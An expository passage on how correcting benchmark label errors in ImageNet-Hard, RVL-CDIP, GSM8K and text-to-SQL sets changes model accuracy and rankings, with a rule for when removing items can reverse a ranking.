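Lenient scoring can only raise accuracy, because it still gives credit for matching a wrong label. Strict scoring leaves out images with no ImageNet class, so it starts from a different score. Under strict scoring, the model gains credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong but loses credit for 13% of those previously marked right, which had matched labels for objects that were not in the picture. The two changes nearly cancel, and the 95% interval for the net gain, −0.2 to 2.2 points, includes zero.

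The ranking of the 103 models barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.93 under strict scoring, so about 96% of pairs of models kept their order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. On a sample from the whole benchmark, where AI judges supplied some of the corrections, tau was 0.90.

Other conclusions can change even when the ranking stays stable. Guo also compared the ImageNet-Hard accuracy of 22 models trained on images and text with the accuracy expected from their scores on ordinary images. The models fell 3.7 points short of the expected accuracy with the original labels but exceeded it by 2.1 points with the corrected ones. On the half that people had relabelled, they still fell short after correction, by 8.4 points instead of 12.5, so the reversal depends on the AI judges' corrections.

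A small net change can also hide large defects, as in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong. When they corrected all the defects they studied and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by only 0.9 to 2.9 points. The defects don't all push scores in the same direction. For example, one leading model loses 11 points without the identification codes stamped on the pages, which give away the document type.

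Even a gain of 1 to 3 points is large for this benchmark, where two successive versions of one leading model differ by 0.19 points. If the test labels are wrong as often as the rest of the labels, the model with the best reported accuracy, 98.8%, must have reproduced wrong labels on at least 9% of the pages.

Rankings can change much more than they did on ImageNet-Hard. Truong and colleagues report that an earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place, although only about 5% of the questions were invalid. The best models answer nearly every GSM8K question correctly, so a few questions can separate the highest-ranked model from the lowest. Correcting a sample of text-to-SQL questions also changed the ranking of systems, many of which had been only a few points apart.

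Evaluators can tell in advance whether excluding items could reverse the order of two systems, because this can happen only if the gap between their scores is smaller than the share of items removed. Removing 5% of items could reverse a 2-point lead but not a 6-point lead. A small gap alone does not make a reversal likely, because the leading system must also have done much better than the other on the removed items.
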